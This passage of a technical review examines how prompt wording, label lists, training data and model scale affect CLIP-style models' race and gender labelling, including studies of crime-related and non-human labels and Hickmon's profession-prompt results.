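$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\cos(v,t_j)=v\cdot\sum_{j=1}^{n}t_j$$

so the 32 prompts for men act like a single prompt with a blended embedding, and so do the 32 for women. The blend can be better than any one prompt, because the quirks of particular phrases partly cancel out, but it is the same for every picture. The top-k rule instead uses different prompts for a toddler and for a pensioner. A very small k depends heavily on a few phrases and a large one brings back the irrelevant ones, so something in between may work best.

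A badly chosen race word does little harm on a gender test, because it appears in both the prompt for men and the matching prompt for women and so weakens both prompts. On a race test, the same word would put one group at a disadvantage. For example, "Arabic" usually refers to the language, and the list has no specific term for Southeast Asian people.

In the notes' example, the best rule, top 11, reached 96.8 percent accuracy on FairFace with a CLIP-style model trained on LAION's two billion image-text pairs. OpenAI's CLIP scored 95.1 percent, but it is a different model, so the difference doesn't show how much the extra prompts helped. Balanced accuracy was slightly higher, at 96.9 percent. Because FairFace's validation set has more men than women, this implies that the model was still about two points more accurate on women than on men.

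The published study, *Scaling Laws in Zero-Shot Gender Classification Using CLIP* (Ceschini, de Oliveira Ramos and Jung, 2025), presents grouped prompts mainly as a way to narrow that kind of difference. This is plausible, because the choice of prompts also sets the cutoff between "man" and "woman". Some of the benefit might therefore come more simply from keeping two prompts and moving the cutoff.

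Gannamaneni (2023) compared two ways to combine prompts on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 pictures of celebrities. The standard method blends the prompts for a label into one. The second method applies the softmax to the individual prompts, so those closest to the picture get most of the weight. It would give "man" 68 percent for the invented picture above. Both methods were 99 percent accurate on gender. The second method raised accuracy from 85 to 86 percent on whether someone is young, and from 50 to 56 percent on pale skin.

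The last result is still very poor, because only about 4 percent of the pictures are labeled "pale" and a program that never used the label would score 96 percent. Combining prompts more cleverly seems to help a little where the prompts already work, but it doesn't help with traits that the prompts describe badly. Similarly, Zhang and Chunara found that combining several phrases worked better than any single phrase for gender but worse than "person of color" alone for race, where the ambiguous phrases lowered the result.

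### Rephrasing a question

Models that answer in words don't need a list of prompts, but someone still has to word the question. In *Ask Me Again Differently*, Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) asked five small models, including Qwen2.5-VL and Phi-4 Multimodal, yes-or-no questions about 5,010 photographs of faces. The questions were about 100 personality traits that nobody can see in a photograph, such as "loyal" and "vulgar". They worded each question in five ways with nearly the same meaning, including "Is the person in the image loyal?", "Does the person look loyal?" and "Can this person be described as loyal?"

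The researchers recorded the probability that each model gave to "Yes". For the same model, this probability differed significantly between wordings, and Qwen could give different answers about the same picture. The answers are therefore unstable, but because these questions have no right answer, the result doesn't show how often rewording would turn a correct race or gender label into a wrong one. Answers to a question about visible gender would probably be more stable than answers to one about loyalty.

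The benchmark, named GRAS after gender, race, age and skin tone, also has a bias score from 0 to 100. The score counts the traits for which a model's answers differ significantly between groups, averaged over the four demographic attributes. All five models scored between 98 and 100.

Those numbers look worse than they are. A personality trait counts if at least one of the five wordings gives a significant difference at the usual 5 percent level. If the five tests were independent, a model with no bias would still have about 23 percent of traits (1 − 0.95⁵) counted by chance. The tests use the same pictures, so the true figure is probably lower. With thousands of pictures, even a tiny difference becomes significant. The scores are far too high to be chance, but they don't measure how large the differences are, and they hardly distinguish one model from another.

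The main recommendation is still sensible: use several wordings, because a single one can give a misleading picture. That applies to CLIP as well.

### What another label can do

Adding a label to CLIP's list can only move pictures from the existing labels to the new one. The number that move depends on how well the new label fits the pictures.

OpenAI's researchers showed that the list of captions affects accuracy, using 515 pictures from surveillance cameras. They wrote a caption for each picture and gave CLIP at least six captions to choose from. It picked the right one 91.8 percent of the time. Then they added at least one caption that was nearly right, such as "parking lot with red car" for a parking lot with a white car. Accuracy dropped to 51.1 percent, and CLIP chose the nearly right caption 40.7 percent of the time, which equals the drop in accuracy.

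A long list of unrelated labels lowers accuracy less. When the same researchers had CLIP name celebrities from their photographs, it was right 59.2 percent of the time with 100 names on the list and 43.3 percent with 1,000. Doubling the list to 2,000 names lowered accuracy by only about one more point, to 42.2 percent.

Some labels in race lists are far apart, such as "Black" and "East Asian", while others are closer together, such as "East Asian" and "Southeast Asian".

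### Crime-related and non-human labels

In another experiment, OpenAI's researchers had CLIP label 10,000 FairFace pictures. They used the 14 labels for race and gender and added three crime-related labels ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four non-human ones ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"). Every picture showed a person, so any use of the seven added labels was an error.

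CLIP gave 4.9 percent of the pictures a non-human label. It gave a crime-related label to 16.5 percent of men and 9.8 percent of women. The DataComp team later repeated the experiment with its own two models. The table shows the percentage of each group in FairFace that got such a label.

| Race | OpenAI's CLIP: non-human | OpenAI's CLIP: crime-related | DataComp, filtered web data: crime-related | DataComp, four more collections: crime-related |
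|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4 | 16.4 | 4.4 | 18.4 |
| White | 5.5 | 24.9 | 24.3 | 16.8 |
| Indian | 7.6 | 24.4 | 8.8 | 21.5 |
| Latino | 3.7 | 10.8 | 14.3 | 22.9 |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0 | 19.7 | 23.7 | 20.9 |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9 | 4.4 | 7.4 | 35.3 |
| East Asian | 0.0 | 1.3 | 8.6 | 30.9 |

OpenAI's researchers noticed that people under 20 were the most likely to get one of the seven labels. They added one more label, "child", and ran the test again. These are the percentages of each age band that got any of the seven:

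| Age band | List without "child" | List with "child" |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0 | 4.3 |
| 10–19 | 29.5 | 14.7 |
| 20–29 | 16.3 | 15.0 |
| 30–39 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| 40–49 | 18.5 | 18.2 |
| 50–59 | 19.1 | 18.6 |
| 60–69 | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| 70 and over | 10.4 | 9.4 |

Both tests used the same model and photographs. The original list had labels for men and women but none for children, so no label fitted a picture of a six-year-old well. If the best of the 14 race and gender prompts had a similarity of 0.20 and "suspicious person" had 0.21, CLIP would choose "suspicious person", even though it is also a poor match. If "child" were then added and had a similarity of 0.26, CLIP would choose it by a wide margin.

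Among people aged 10 to 19, the rate fell by half, presumably because "child" describes an 11-year-old much better than a 19-year-old. Adding the label "teenager" might have lowered it further.

The extra label is a drawback if the tester also wants to know race or gender, because "child" specifies neither. When a girl's label changes from "Indian woman" to "child", the description becomes more accurate but loses her correct gender.

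The results for adults are harder to explain, because the list did include suitable labels for them, yet between about 9 and 19 percent of each adult age band still got a crime-related or non-human label. Part of the reason may be that the right label matched weakly. "Suspicious person" is the only one of the 21 labels that contains the word "person", and CLIP often matches White faces better with "person" than with any race prompt. This would help explain why White faces had the highest rate of crime-related labels and East Asian faces the lowest. But it doesn't explain why the rate for Indian faces was almost as high as for White faces, since CLIP nearly always matches Indian faces better with a race prompt than with plain "person".

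A weak match doesn't explain the non-human labels for Black faces very well either, because the prompt that names their race usually fits them closely. Some of those faces may have been children's, and children got non-human labels more often than adults did. Apart from that, the most likely cause is an association that CLIP learned from its training data.

That source would fit the DataComp repeat, where non-human labels almost vanished. Neither model gave one to more than 0.2 percent of any racial group, on FairFace or on UTKFace. The repeat put the crime-related and non-human labels in separate lists, but a shorter list leaves the non-human labels with fewer competitors and could only have made them more common, so this change can't explain the low rates.

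Crime-related labels remained frequent, but the groups that got them most often changed. The model trained on filtered web data gave them most often to White and Middle Eastern faces and least often to Black faces. When four more collections were added to the training data, the share of Southeast Asian faces given these labels rose from 7.4 to 35.3 percent, the highest of any group. Both models were tested on the same pictures and labels, so this change comes from the training data.

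Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, ran a version of the test in which "human being" was the only suitable label, listed alongside OpenAI's seven extra labels. They used 597 studio portraits from the Chicago Face Database of people wearing the same grey T-shirt and a neutral expression. Non-human labels again got probabilities close to zero. But "criminal" was common, and its frequency varied widely between models. Across six combinations of model size and training data, it ranged from 12 to 99 percent for Black men, from 8 to 89 percent for White men, and from 0 to 11 percent for Asian women.

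People rarely caption a portrait "human being", so this label is probably a weak match for almost every face. If the list had included "man" and "woman", the rates might have been much lower. The large differences between groups are harder to explain by the label, since it was the same for everyone, although it may fit some groups better than others.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that the models' brittleness allows for "trivially flipping the results to favor another narrative", for example by replacing "human being" with a synonym. For this reason, they chose the most standard options they could find. That protects against picking a list to get a desired result, but a standard list can still be a poor one. The rates are best read as results for this particular list, not as a measure of how often CLIP-style models would call people criminals in general.

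### Before comparing two published scores

Chettaoui and colleagues report 98.4 percent accuracy on gender for a smaller version of CLIP than the one that scored 95.1 percent in Ceschini's repeat of OpenAI's test. These scores don't establish which version is better at labelling gender, because the tests also differed in their prompts and images. Chettaoui and colleagues used two prompts, with the wording "female person", and tested on BFW, whereas Ceschini used 14 prompts, with phrases like "black woman", and tested on FairFace. Any of these differences could account for the three-point gap.

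A fair comparison needs at least the following details from both studies:

- the exact prompts, including the template around the label
- the complete list of labels, including any that fit none of the pictures
- the rule that turns similarities into a label, and any merging of labels afterwards
- the pictures that the researchers used to choose the prompts or the rule

Trying many options on the test pictures and reporting the best one inflates the score. Ceschini's notes describe trying 20 values of k and picking the best method for each model. On the whole FairFace validation set, the inflation is small. If 20 rules were equally good and their errors independent, the best would beat the average by about 0.3 points by chance. For the 396 Middle Eastern women in that set, the gap would be about 1.6 points, as large as many published differences between groups.

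The rule for assigning labels can also change what a study appears to find about bias. OpenAI's researchers gave CLIP a list of 300 occupations and photographs of members of the US Congress, and kept every label whose probability passed a cutoff. With the cutoff at 4 percent, the top labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5 percent, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

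Giving two models identical prompts removes most of these problems, but the wording may still suit one model better. Researchers can check for this by running both models with several reasonable wordings and reporting each model's range of scores. If the ranges overlap, the ranking may depend on the wording.

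## Why do prompts that name a profession score higher than demographic-only prompts?

Hickmon gave CLIP the same photographs of people at work and the same list of seven races several times, changing only the wording of the prompts. CLIP picked the expected race for 44.65 percent of the pictures when the prompts named a profession as well as a race, and for 28.20 percent when they named just the race. The whole gain seems to come from people labelled White, while accuracy on everyone else taken together seems to have fallen.

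### Four ways to write a race prompt

The experiment used ViT-L/14 and test pictures from IdenProf, and CLIP's answer counts as correct if it agrees with FairFace's own classifier.

*Multimodal Approaches to Fair Image Classification*, the longer 2024 version of the study, lists the prompts for race:

| The prompts name | Example | Prompts per race | Accuracy on race |
|---|---|---|---|
| race only | a photo of a black person | 1 | 28.20% |
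| race and gender | a photo of a black male | 2 | 28.61% |
| race and age | a photo of a 30-39 year old black person | 9 | 25.69% |
| race and profession | a photo of a black doctor | 10 | 44.65% |

A fifth style adds a race from a shorter list of four, which makes sense only when CLIP is labelling something other than race.

The prompts for every race name the same ten professions, so the profession words alone can't indicate which race is correct. Hickmon describes averaging the embeddings of all the prompts for a label, so the label "Black" was probably an average of ten prompts, from "a photo of a black chef" to "a photo of a black waiter", rather than a single prompt that matched the job in the picture.

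The study describes a test set of 2,000 pictures, 200 for each profession, but the published percentages fit a total of 1,234 instead. For example, 28.61 percent of 2,000 would be 572.2 pictures, which isn't a whole number. Judging by the percentages for recognising professions, the results cover 149 to 167 of the 200 pictures for each of chefs, doctors, judges, pilots, police officers and waiters, but only 84 of engineers, 74 of mechanics, 61 of farmers and 51 of firefighters.

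A likely reason is that FairFace's classifier works on cropped faces. Firefighters wear helmets and masks, and mechanics and farmers often look down at their work, so Hickmon may have had to leave out pictures in which the software detected no face.

On 1,234 pictures, profession prompts gave 551 correct answers and race-only prompts gave 348, a difference of 203 that is far too large to be chance. Adding gender gave only five more correct answers, which is too few to be meaningful, and adding age gave 31 fewer.

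### Mixing generated pictures into the labels

Hickmon's main aim was to test D3G (Diverse Demographic Data Generation), a way to improve CLIP's labels without further training. It works like this:

1. The image generator Stable Diffusion XL draws one picture for each prompt, or five in another version of the method. With profession prompts, that makes 70 or 350 pictures for the seven races.
2. CLIP's image encoder turns these pictures into embeddings, and the program averages them for each race.
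3. The program mixes that average with the text embedding for the same race.
4. CLIP compares the photograph with the seven mixed embeddings and picks the best match.

If t is the text embedding for race r and g is the average embedding of its generated pictures, the mixture is

$$m_r=w\,t_r+(1-w)\,g_r$$

Pictures are closer to other pictures than to text in CLIP's embedding space, so a label made partly from generated pictures might match a photograph better. The last column below gives the weight on these pictures, 1 − w, for each of the two versions in order.

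| The prompts name | One picture per prompt | Five pictures per prompt | Weight on the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| race only | 31.85% | 32.33% | 0.32 and 0.31 |
| race and gender | 32.90% | 33.55% | 0.32 and 0.33 |
| race and age | 30.96% | 32.25% | 0.33 and 0.32 |
| race and profession | 45.38% | 45.46% | 0.10 and 0.08 |

D3G raised accuracy in every row, but the way Hickmon chose the weight made a drop almost impossible. Hickmon tried every value of w from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one that scored best. The paper doesn't mention separate pictures for this step. Setting w = 1 gives CLIP with text alone, so the best weight can't score lower than that on the pictures used to choose it.

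D3G raised the number of correctly labeled pictures by nine or ten with profession prompts and by 45 to 81 with the other prompts. The search for the best weight could account for all of the gain with profession prompts. It probably inflated the larger gains too, but it is unlikely to have produced them by itself.

Hickmon warns that the generated pictures can carry stereotypes, and that D3G offsets biases without removing them. D3G could even make CLIP's labels less fair if the pictures for one group are bad.

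CLIP was far better at labeling profession than race. It got 95.14 percent of professions right with prompts like "a photo of a doctor", and between 94.73 and 96.52 percent when the prompts also mentioned race, gender or age. D3G added less than one point to any of these scores. Demographic words therefore make little difference when CLIP labels professions, even though profession words help it a lot with race. The tables cover only these two tasks, so it is unknown whether profession prompts also help with gender or age.

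### Hickmon's explanation

Hickmon attributes the effect to CLIP's training data. Captions on the internet probably mention people's jobs more than their race, so CLIP would have learned the words for jobs better. A prompt that names a profession gives it one of those words to match.

Hickmon also warns that the improvement could come from either the job words or the generated pictures of people at work. Most of it came from the job words, because adding the pictures to the profession prompts raised scores by less than one percentage point over text alone. Another concern is that IdenProf was built around professions, which could favour prompts that name them. That question is still open, and Hickmon planned to repeat the test on FairFace, where the cropped faces show very little of anyone's job.

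The training-data explanation also doesn't show why naming a profession would help CLIP label race. Training on images of doctors helps CLIP distinguish a doctor from a chef, but this test required it to distinguish a White doctor from a Latino doctor, and the prompts for both contain the word "doctor".

### Which answers changed

Hickmon breaks the results down by race only for D3G, and gives percentages without picture counts. The counts below were worked out from its percentages for the version with one generated picture per prompt. They reproduce every published percentage for that version, and each column's total matches the published overall accuracy.

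| Race label | Pictures | Correct: race only | Correct: with gender | Correct: with age | Correct: with profession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 415 | 37 | 75 | 51 | 283 |
| Middle Eastern | 355 | 116 | 124 | 105 | 49 |
| East Asian | 237 | 125 | 83 | 103 | 103 |
| Black | 134 | 89 | 98 | 92 | 95 |
| Southeast Asian | 34 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Indian | 33 | 20 | 17 | 23 | 19 |
| Latino | 26 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
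| All | 1,234 | 393 | 406 | 382 | 560 |
| Balanced accuracy | | 34.5% | 34.6% | 35.7% | 41.4% |

Profession prompts gave 167 more correct answers than race-only prompts. Correct answers for White people rose by 246, from 37 to 283. For everyone else combined, they fell by 79, from 356 to 277 out of 819. Most of that loss was among Middle Eastern people, for whom correct answers fell from 116 to 49.

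Balanced accuracy, which counts every race equally, rose by only 7 points. All of that rise came from White people, because the average over the other six races fell from 38.8 to 37.0 percent. A program that always answered "White" would label 33.6 percent of these pictures correctly, more than CLIP did with race-only prompts.

The size of the gain therefore depends on the share of White people in the pictures. If CLIP's accuracy on White people and its accuracy on everyone else each stayed the same across collections, profession prompts would score higher than race-only prompts on any collection that is more than about 14 percent White. On a collection with no White people, they would score about 10 points lower. On one that is 91 percent White, profession prompts would score about 65 percent and race-only prompts about 12 percent.

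Prompts that name a profession score higher mostly because CLIP answers "White" more often, and it switches to that label more often for White people than for others. If 65 percent of the race-only answers were changed to "White" at random, about as many White people would be labeled correctly as with profession prompts (283), but correct answers for everyone else would drop from 356 to about 124. With profession prompts, CLIP still labeled 277 of those other people correctly.

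That could mean the job words help CLIP recognise White people, or that they just raise the "White" score on every picture, which would first change the labels of faces that CLIP had almost labelled White. Adding a fixed amount to the "White" score on the race-only prompts, until CLIP gets 283 White people right, would help tell which. If CLIP still gets about 277 of the others right, then changing the cutoff works as well as adding the job words.

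The percentages in the breakdown also don't show which wrong labels CLIP gave. With profession prompts, it mislabelled 542 people whose dataset label wasn't White. Its White label could be right anywhere from 34 percent of the time, if it called all of them White, to 100 percent, if it called none of them White.

The two columns also give different weights to generated pictures, about a third in the race-only column and a tenth in the profession column. This could have caused some of the difference between the columns, but probably not most of it. With text alone, race-only prompts gave 348 correct answers. If 283 of those had been for White people, CLIP would have labeled only 65 of the other 819 people correctly, or 8 percent, which would be remarkably low for a model that usually labels Black people well. The version with five generated pictures per prompt shows the same shift, with correct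 answers rising from 39 to 286 for White people and falling from 360 to 275 for everyone else.

Some of Hickmon's more detailed conclusions rest on very few pictures. For instance, Hickmon identifies age as the most useful addition for recognising Indian people, but that means 23 correct answers instead of 20.

### Why the same words in every label should cancel out

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, found that CLIP's embedding of a combined phrase is often close to a sum of parts, with one part for each word that varies. For a race and a job, that gives

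$$t_{\text{white doctor}}\approx t_0+a_{\text{white}}+b_{\text{doctor}}$$

Here t₀ is what all the prompts have in common, a is the part for the race and b is the part for the job. Now compare two races on a picture with embedding v:

$$v\cdot t_{\text{white doctor}}-v\cdot t_{\text{Latino doctor}}\approx v\cdot(a_{\text{white}}-a_{\text{Latino}})$$

The job cancels out, so if the sum were exact, CLIP would rank the races in the same order whether the prompts said "doctor", "chef" or "person", or averaged ten jobs. The only differences would come from scaling the embeddings to the same length, which has a small effect.

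At least 203 pictures got a different label with text alone, so the phrase "white doctor" must have something that "white" and "doctor" don't have separately. Trager and colleagues give the example of "green house", which means more than a house that is green. This extra meaning may be small in most phrases, but CLIP's race labels often depend on differences in similarity of around 0.01.

Words shared by every label can greatly affect accuracy in other tests too. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) had CLIP sort satellite pictures by what was on the ground. Adding "land use" to every label raised accuracy from 40.78 to 48.86 percent. They suggest that a general term like this clarifies ambiguous labels, such as "boxer", which can mean a dog or an athlete. That explanation doesn't carry over easily to race prompts, because "person" already makes clear that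 "white" describes a human being.

Several things could produce the extra part, and most of them would be cheap to test.

### Job words might account for the scene

Suppose a photograph shows a firefighter beside a red engine. Neither "a photo of a black person" nor "a photo of a white person" mentions the engine, but one may happen to match it slightly better, and that could decide the label. If both prompts included "firefighter", that word might account for the engine, so the label would depend more on how well the race words match the person.

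*PerceptionCLIP* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on objects. The researchers altered ImageNet pictures in 13 ways, such as turning them upside down or blurring them, and added the same description to every label. A correct description ("upside-down") raised accuracy by 1.16 points on average, a wrong one ("upright") by 0.57, and a string of random characters by 0.64. Naming the true context therefore raised accuracy by about half a point more than naming a false one, compared with an effect of 16 points in Hickmon's study.

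Another of their tests, which labeled celebrities' hair as dark or blond, is closer to the race results because it used photographs of people and the same version of CLIP. When the prompts also covered gender, age and race, average accuracy fell from 87 to 83 percent, but accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 77 to 81 percent. The extra words mainly changed who got the wrong label, as they seem to have done in Hickmon's study.

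This explanation has another problem if the race prompts were averages over ten jobs. Nine of the ten jobs would be wrong for any given picture, so the average would describe the scene rather badly.

A better test would use one profession at a time. Each picture would get seven prompts with the right profession, seven with a wrong one, and seven with random characters, as An and colleagues did with their descriptions. CLIP names the right profession about 95 percent of the time, so it could supply the profession for each picture. If prompts with the right profession score no higher than prompts with a wrong one, the scene doesn't explain why naming a profession helps.

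### Averaging ten prompts might help by itself

Averaging several prompts for one label usually makes CLIP a little more accurate, whatever the prompts contain. Roth and colleagues compared descriptions of each label, written by the language model GPT-3, with strings of random words and characters. Across eight image datasets, average accuracy was 57.34 percent for plain CLIP, 58.56 percent with the GPT-3 descriptions and 58.57 percent with the random strings. They conclude that most of the benefit came from averaging rather than from the descriptions' meaning.

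That benefit is about one point, though. The age prompts had the lowest accuracy of all despite there being nine of them for each race, which suggests that averaging isn't the main cause.

Averaging could still favour one race by accident. Cosine similarity ignores the length of an embedding, so it has the same effect as stretching every average back to length 1. When ten prompts point in more varied directions, their average is shorter and gets stretched more. If s is the average similarity between the ten prompts, the length of their average is

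$$\sqrt{\frac{1+9s}{10}}$$

In an invented example, every prompt for two races has a similarity of 0.240 to the same picture. If s is 0.80 for the first race and 0.75 for the second, the lengths are 0.906 and 0.880, and the similarities after stretching are 0.265 and 0.273. The second race scores higher, although its prompts matched the picture no better. Nobody has reported the actual values of s for the race prompts.

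A tester could measure the effect of averaging alone by replacing the ten jobs with ten random strings. To check whether rescaling the averaged prompt embedding to unit length affects the scores, the tester could average the similarities to the ten prompts instead of averaging their embeddings.

### "White person" might be the real problem

Profession prompts add a job, but they also leave out the word "person". Accuracy for White people was lowest with the two prompt styles that keep that word, at 8.9 percent for race-only prompts and 12.3 percent for prompts that add age. It was 18.1 percent with "white male" and "white female", and 68.2 percent with professions. The order is the same with five generated pictures per prompt.

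This would fit the markedness argument that captions rarely call someone a "white person" unless race is the subject. CLIP might then link "white person", but not "white pilot", with unusual pictures. But "white person" isn't a problem in every list of labels. Chettaoui and colleagues used it in a list of four races, without Latino or Middle Eastern, and CLIP labelled 98 percent of White faces correctly.

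Two new sets of prompts would show whether profession prompts score higher because they drop the word "person" or because they add a job. "A photo of a white adult" drops "person" without adding a job, while "a photo of a white person who works as a doctor" adds a job and keeps "person". If accuracy on White people jumps with the first set, the phrase "white person" is causing the low scores, but if it jumps only with the second, the added job is raising them.

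### "White" might match coats and uniforms

Many doctors and chefs wear white, and so do some pilots and waiters. A prompt such as "a photo of a white doctor" might match a picture because of the white coat, whatever the wearer's race. This is a conjecture, but CLIP has a weakness that would make it possible.

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) tested whether CLIP can tell which colour belongs to which object. Given a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, CLIP had to choose between the correct description and one with the colours swapped. It chose correctly 56, 51 and 50 percent of the time on three datasets, where guessing would give 50 percent. If CLIP can't match colours to objects, it may also fail to distinguish a white doctor from a doctor in a white coat.

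*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) describes a related tendency called concept association bias. A model that treats a text as an unordered collection of ideas tends to infer how those ideas are connected from typical pairings in its training data, such as white coats and doctors.

Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) provide some evidence against the conjecture in *Color in Visual-Language Models*. They showed CLIP simple shapes on plain backgrounds and had it choose from 11 colours. When a white, grey or black shape was on a coloured background, CLIP chose the background colour 99.7 percent of the time and the shape's colour 0.2 percent of the time. Asking specifically for the object's colour made no difference. CLIP seems to overlook white when a brighter colour is present, as it is in most photographs.

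But in that test, the list of labels also included the brighter colours. A list of races has only two colour words, "white" and "black", so CLIP can't choose "red" or "blue" over "white" when a photo shows a white coat. When the shape and the background were both white, grey or black, CLIP nearly always named the colour of one of them correctly. The experiment makes the coat conjecture less likely but doesn't rule it out.

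Chefs and doctors appear in only 323 of the 1,234 pictures, which limits how much their coats could explain. If White people are as common among them as in the other professions, about 109 of the pictures labelled White show a chef or a doctor. Even if CLIP got all of those wrong with race-only prompts and right with profession prompts, they would account for less than half of the 246 extra correct answers.

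Breaking the scores down by profession would test whether coats cause the gain. If they do, the gain should be large for chefs and doctors and small for mechanics, and CLIP should call many Black and Asian doctors White. Researchers could also recolour the coats in the pictures and see whether the race labels change.

### The race labels might be wrong

IdenProf's creators counted 91.1 percent of the people in the dataset as White. FairFace's classifier labeled 415 of the 1,234 pictures as White, or 33.6 percent. The 766 missing pictures can't explain the difference, because the share would be only 59 percent even if they all showed White people.

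Broader categories don't explain it either. If the makers' figure holds for the test pictures, about 178 of the 2,000 show people who aren't White. The classifier labelled 438 as East Asian, Southeast Asian, Black or Indian, not counting those it labelled Middle Eastern or Latino. At least one of the two counts must be badly wrong for these pictures.

Kärkkäinen and Joo found that their classifier recognised 93 percent of White faces in photographs from outside FairFace. At that rate, it should have labelled more than 1,000 of these pictures White if the makers' figure is right. The classifier may do much worse on people in hats and uniforms, or the makers may have miscounted, but it isn't clear which.

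Wrong labels can't create the gain by themselves, because both kinds of prompt were scored against the same labels, but they could change what the gain means. With profession prompts, CLIP gave 67 fewer correct answers for people labelled Middle Eastern. If many of those people are White, and CLIP switched to labelling them White, then some of those losses are corrections, and profession prompts work better than the scores suggest. If the labels are right, profession prompts make CLIP worse at recognising Middle Eastern people.

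People could label 1,234 pictures in a few days, and researchers could then rescore CLIP's existing answers against those labels. An even better check would be to repeat the test on photographs of people who have stated their own race, with and without signs of their job in the picture.

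## Do larger models, more data or debiasing methods narrow the gaps?

Larger CLIP-style models seem to label gender slightly more accurately and evenly than smaller ones, while more training data hasn't clearly helped. Results for harmful labels such as "criminal" are mixed. Most debiasing methods are designed to hide race or gender from the model, so they are a poor fit for anyone who needs those labels to be accurate.

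### The people in LAION-400M

OpenAI has kept CLIP's training data private, so researchers study public collections instead. Several OpenCLIP models were trained on one of these, LAION-400M. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* labels the people in the 376 million image-text pairs that could still be downloaded.

A detection program drew 276.8 million boxes around people. The researchers discarded boxes with a side under 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels are unreliable at that size, which left 199.9 million. Three vision-language models labelled a sample of these. The researchers trained a gender classifier and a race classifier, mostly on examples where all three models agreed, and used these classifiers to label the whole collection. The gender classifier matched human labels 95 percent of the time on one outside dataset and 90 percent on FACET.

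About 42 percent of the boxes show men and 35 percent show women. The rest show a mixed group or give no clear sign of gender. More than half of the boxes have no clear race label. White people are the largest labelled group, at about 28 percent of all boxes. That is roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group.

The words that captions pair with each group of people also affect what a model learns. The researchers searched the captions for 63 crime-related words and compared the people in the matching pictures with those in the whole collection. Relative to each group's share of the collection, its share of the matching pictures was 57 percent higher for men, 51 percent higher for Black people and 206 percent higher for Middle Eastern people, but 22 percent lower for both White and East Asian people. Because the collection has four White people for every Black person,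 the matching pictures would still show about twice as many White people as Black people.

### Predicting a model's associations from its data

The same study tested whether such counts predict what CLIP learns about gender. The researchers took more than 2,000 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the captions that contain it and calculated how often the picture shows women, leaving out pictures that show both men and women. They then measured how much closer CLIP places the word to pictures of women than to pictures of men:

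$$d(c)=\frac{\bar{s}_F(c)-\bar{s}_M(c)}{\sigma(c)}$$

Here F is a set of pictures of women and M is a set of pictures of men. The two terms in the numerator are the average cosine similarities between the word c and the pictures in each set. A positive value means the word is, on average, more similar to the pictures of women. Dividing by σ(c), the standard deviation of the similarities across both sets, puts all the words on the same scale.

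A straight line through the results accounted for 57 to 71 percent of the variation between words (an R² of 0.57 to 0.71), depending on the pictures in F and M. The researchers also had two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion draw 100 people for each word and counted the women. The line fitted these results about as well, with an R² of 0.63 and 0.64. The researchers write that the data predict 60 to 70 percent of the gender bias in these models.

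The training data is therefore a very plausible source of the associations, but balanced captions might not remove 60 to 70 percent of them. The researchers didn't retrain any model on altered data, and something other than gender could produce part of the match. For example, if LAION's pictures of men contain more boats and uniforms, CLIP might place "sailor" near them for that reason. A direct test would train two models on data that differs only in how often women appear with each word.

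R² also doesn't show whether a model copies the imbalance in its data or exaggerates it. If CLIP's bias for every word doubled, R² would stay the same, because the points would fit a straight line equally well.

The result also has little bearing on how accurately CLIP labels gender. A model could link "sailor" strongly with men and still recognise every female sailor as a woman, because a gender test compares "man" with "woman" and doesn't use "sailor". The analysis was inconclusive for race because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who aren't White.

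### Accuracy in larger models and with more data

Ceschini and colleagues measured how accurately OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data, label people by gender. Larger models were slightly more accurate and slightly fairer, but models with more training data were not. The researchers conclude that raw data alone is not enough.

Other results fit that conclusion. In the test by Chettaoui and colleagues, OpenCLIP was one percentage point less accurate on gender than OpenAI's CLIP, although it had trained on five times as many image-caption pairs. The two models also trained on different kinds of data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount. More data probably didn't help because 400 million captions already contain a huge number of words like "woman" and "his". The remaining errors probably involve faces that are hard to label, such as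 those of babies, and more captions of the same kind would do little to reduce them.

There is much less evidence on race. Birhane and colleagues ran a small test on the Chicago Face Database, in which people chose their own race and gender from a short list. The labels were the eight combinations of race and gender, from "asian man" to "white woman". OpenCLIP labelled some Latino people as Asian with high confidence, and did so more often after training on two billion image-text pairs than on 400 million. The researchers suspect that the models link a fold of skin at the inner corner of the eye only with Asian people, although it occurs in many groups. If they are right, training on more data strengthened this mistaken association.

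### More data and the label "criminal"

In their main experiment, Birhane and colleagues ran their version of OpenAI's harmful-label test on 14 versions of OpenCLIP. The table shows the percentage of each group that a small and a large model labelled "criminal" after training on 400 million or two billion image-text pairs.

| Group | Small model (ViT-B/32), 400 million | Small model, 2 billion | Large model (ViT-L/14), 400 million | Large model, 2 billion |
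|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 99.5 | 79.6 | 12.4 | 77.4 |
| Latino men | 98.1 | 51.0 | 1.9 | 71.2 |
| White men | 89.2 | 33.3 | 8.1 | 61.3 |
| Asian men | 88.9 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 28.8 |
| Black women | 81.5 | 8.2 | 21.2 | 41.3 |
| Latina women | 16.1 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 39.3 |
| White women | 9.4 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 23.3 |
| Asian women | 10.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |

More data made this label much more common in the large model, where the rate rose by 65 percentage points for Black men and 69 for Latino men. The paper's abstract emphasises this increase. The label became less common in the small model and, for every group except White women, in a third size, ViT-B/16.

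That rise looks different when broken down by label. These are the large model's changes, in percentage points, when the training data grew from 400 million to two billion pairs. For some groups, they differ by a point or two from the table above.

| Group | "criminal" | "suspicious person" | "human being" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | +63 | −65 | +1 |
| Latino men | +69 | −75 | +6 |
| White men | +54 | −52 | −2 |
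| Asian men | +29 | −79 | +50 |
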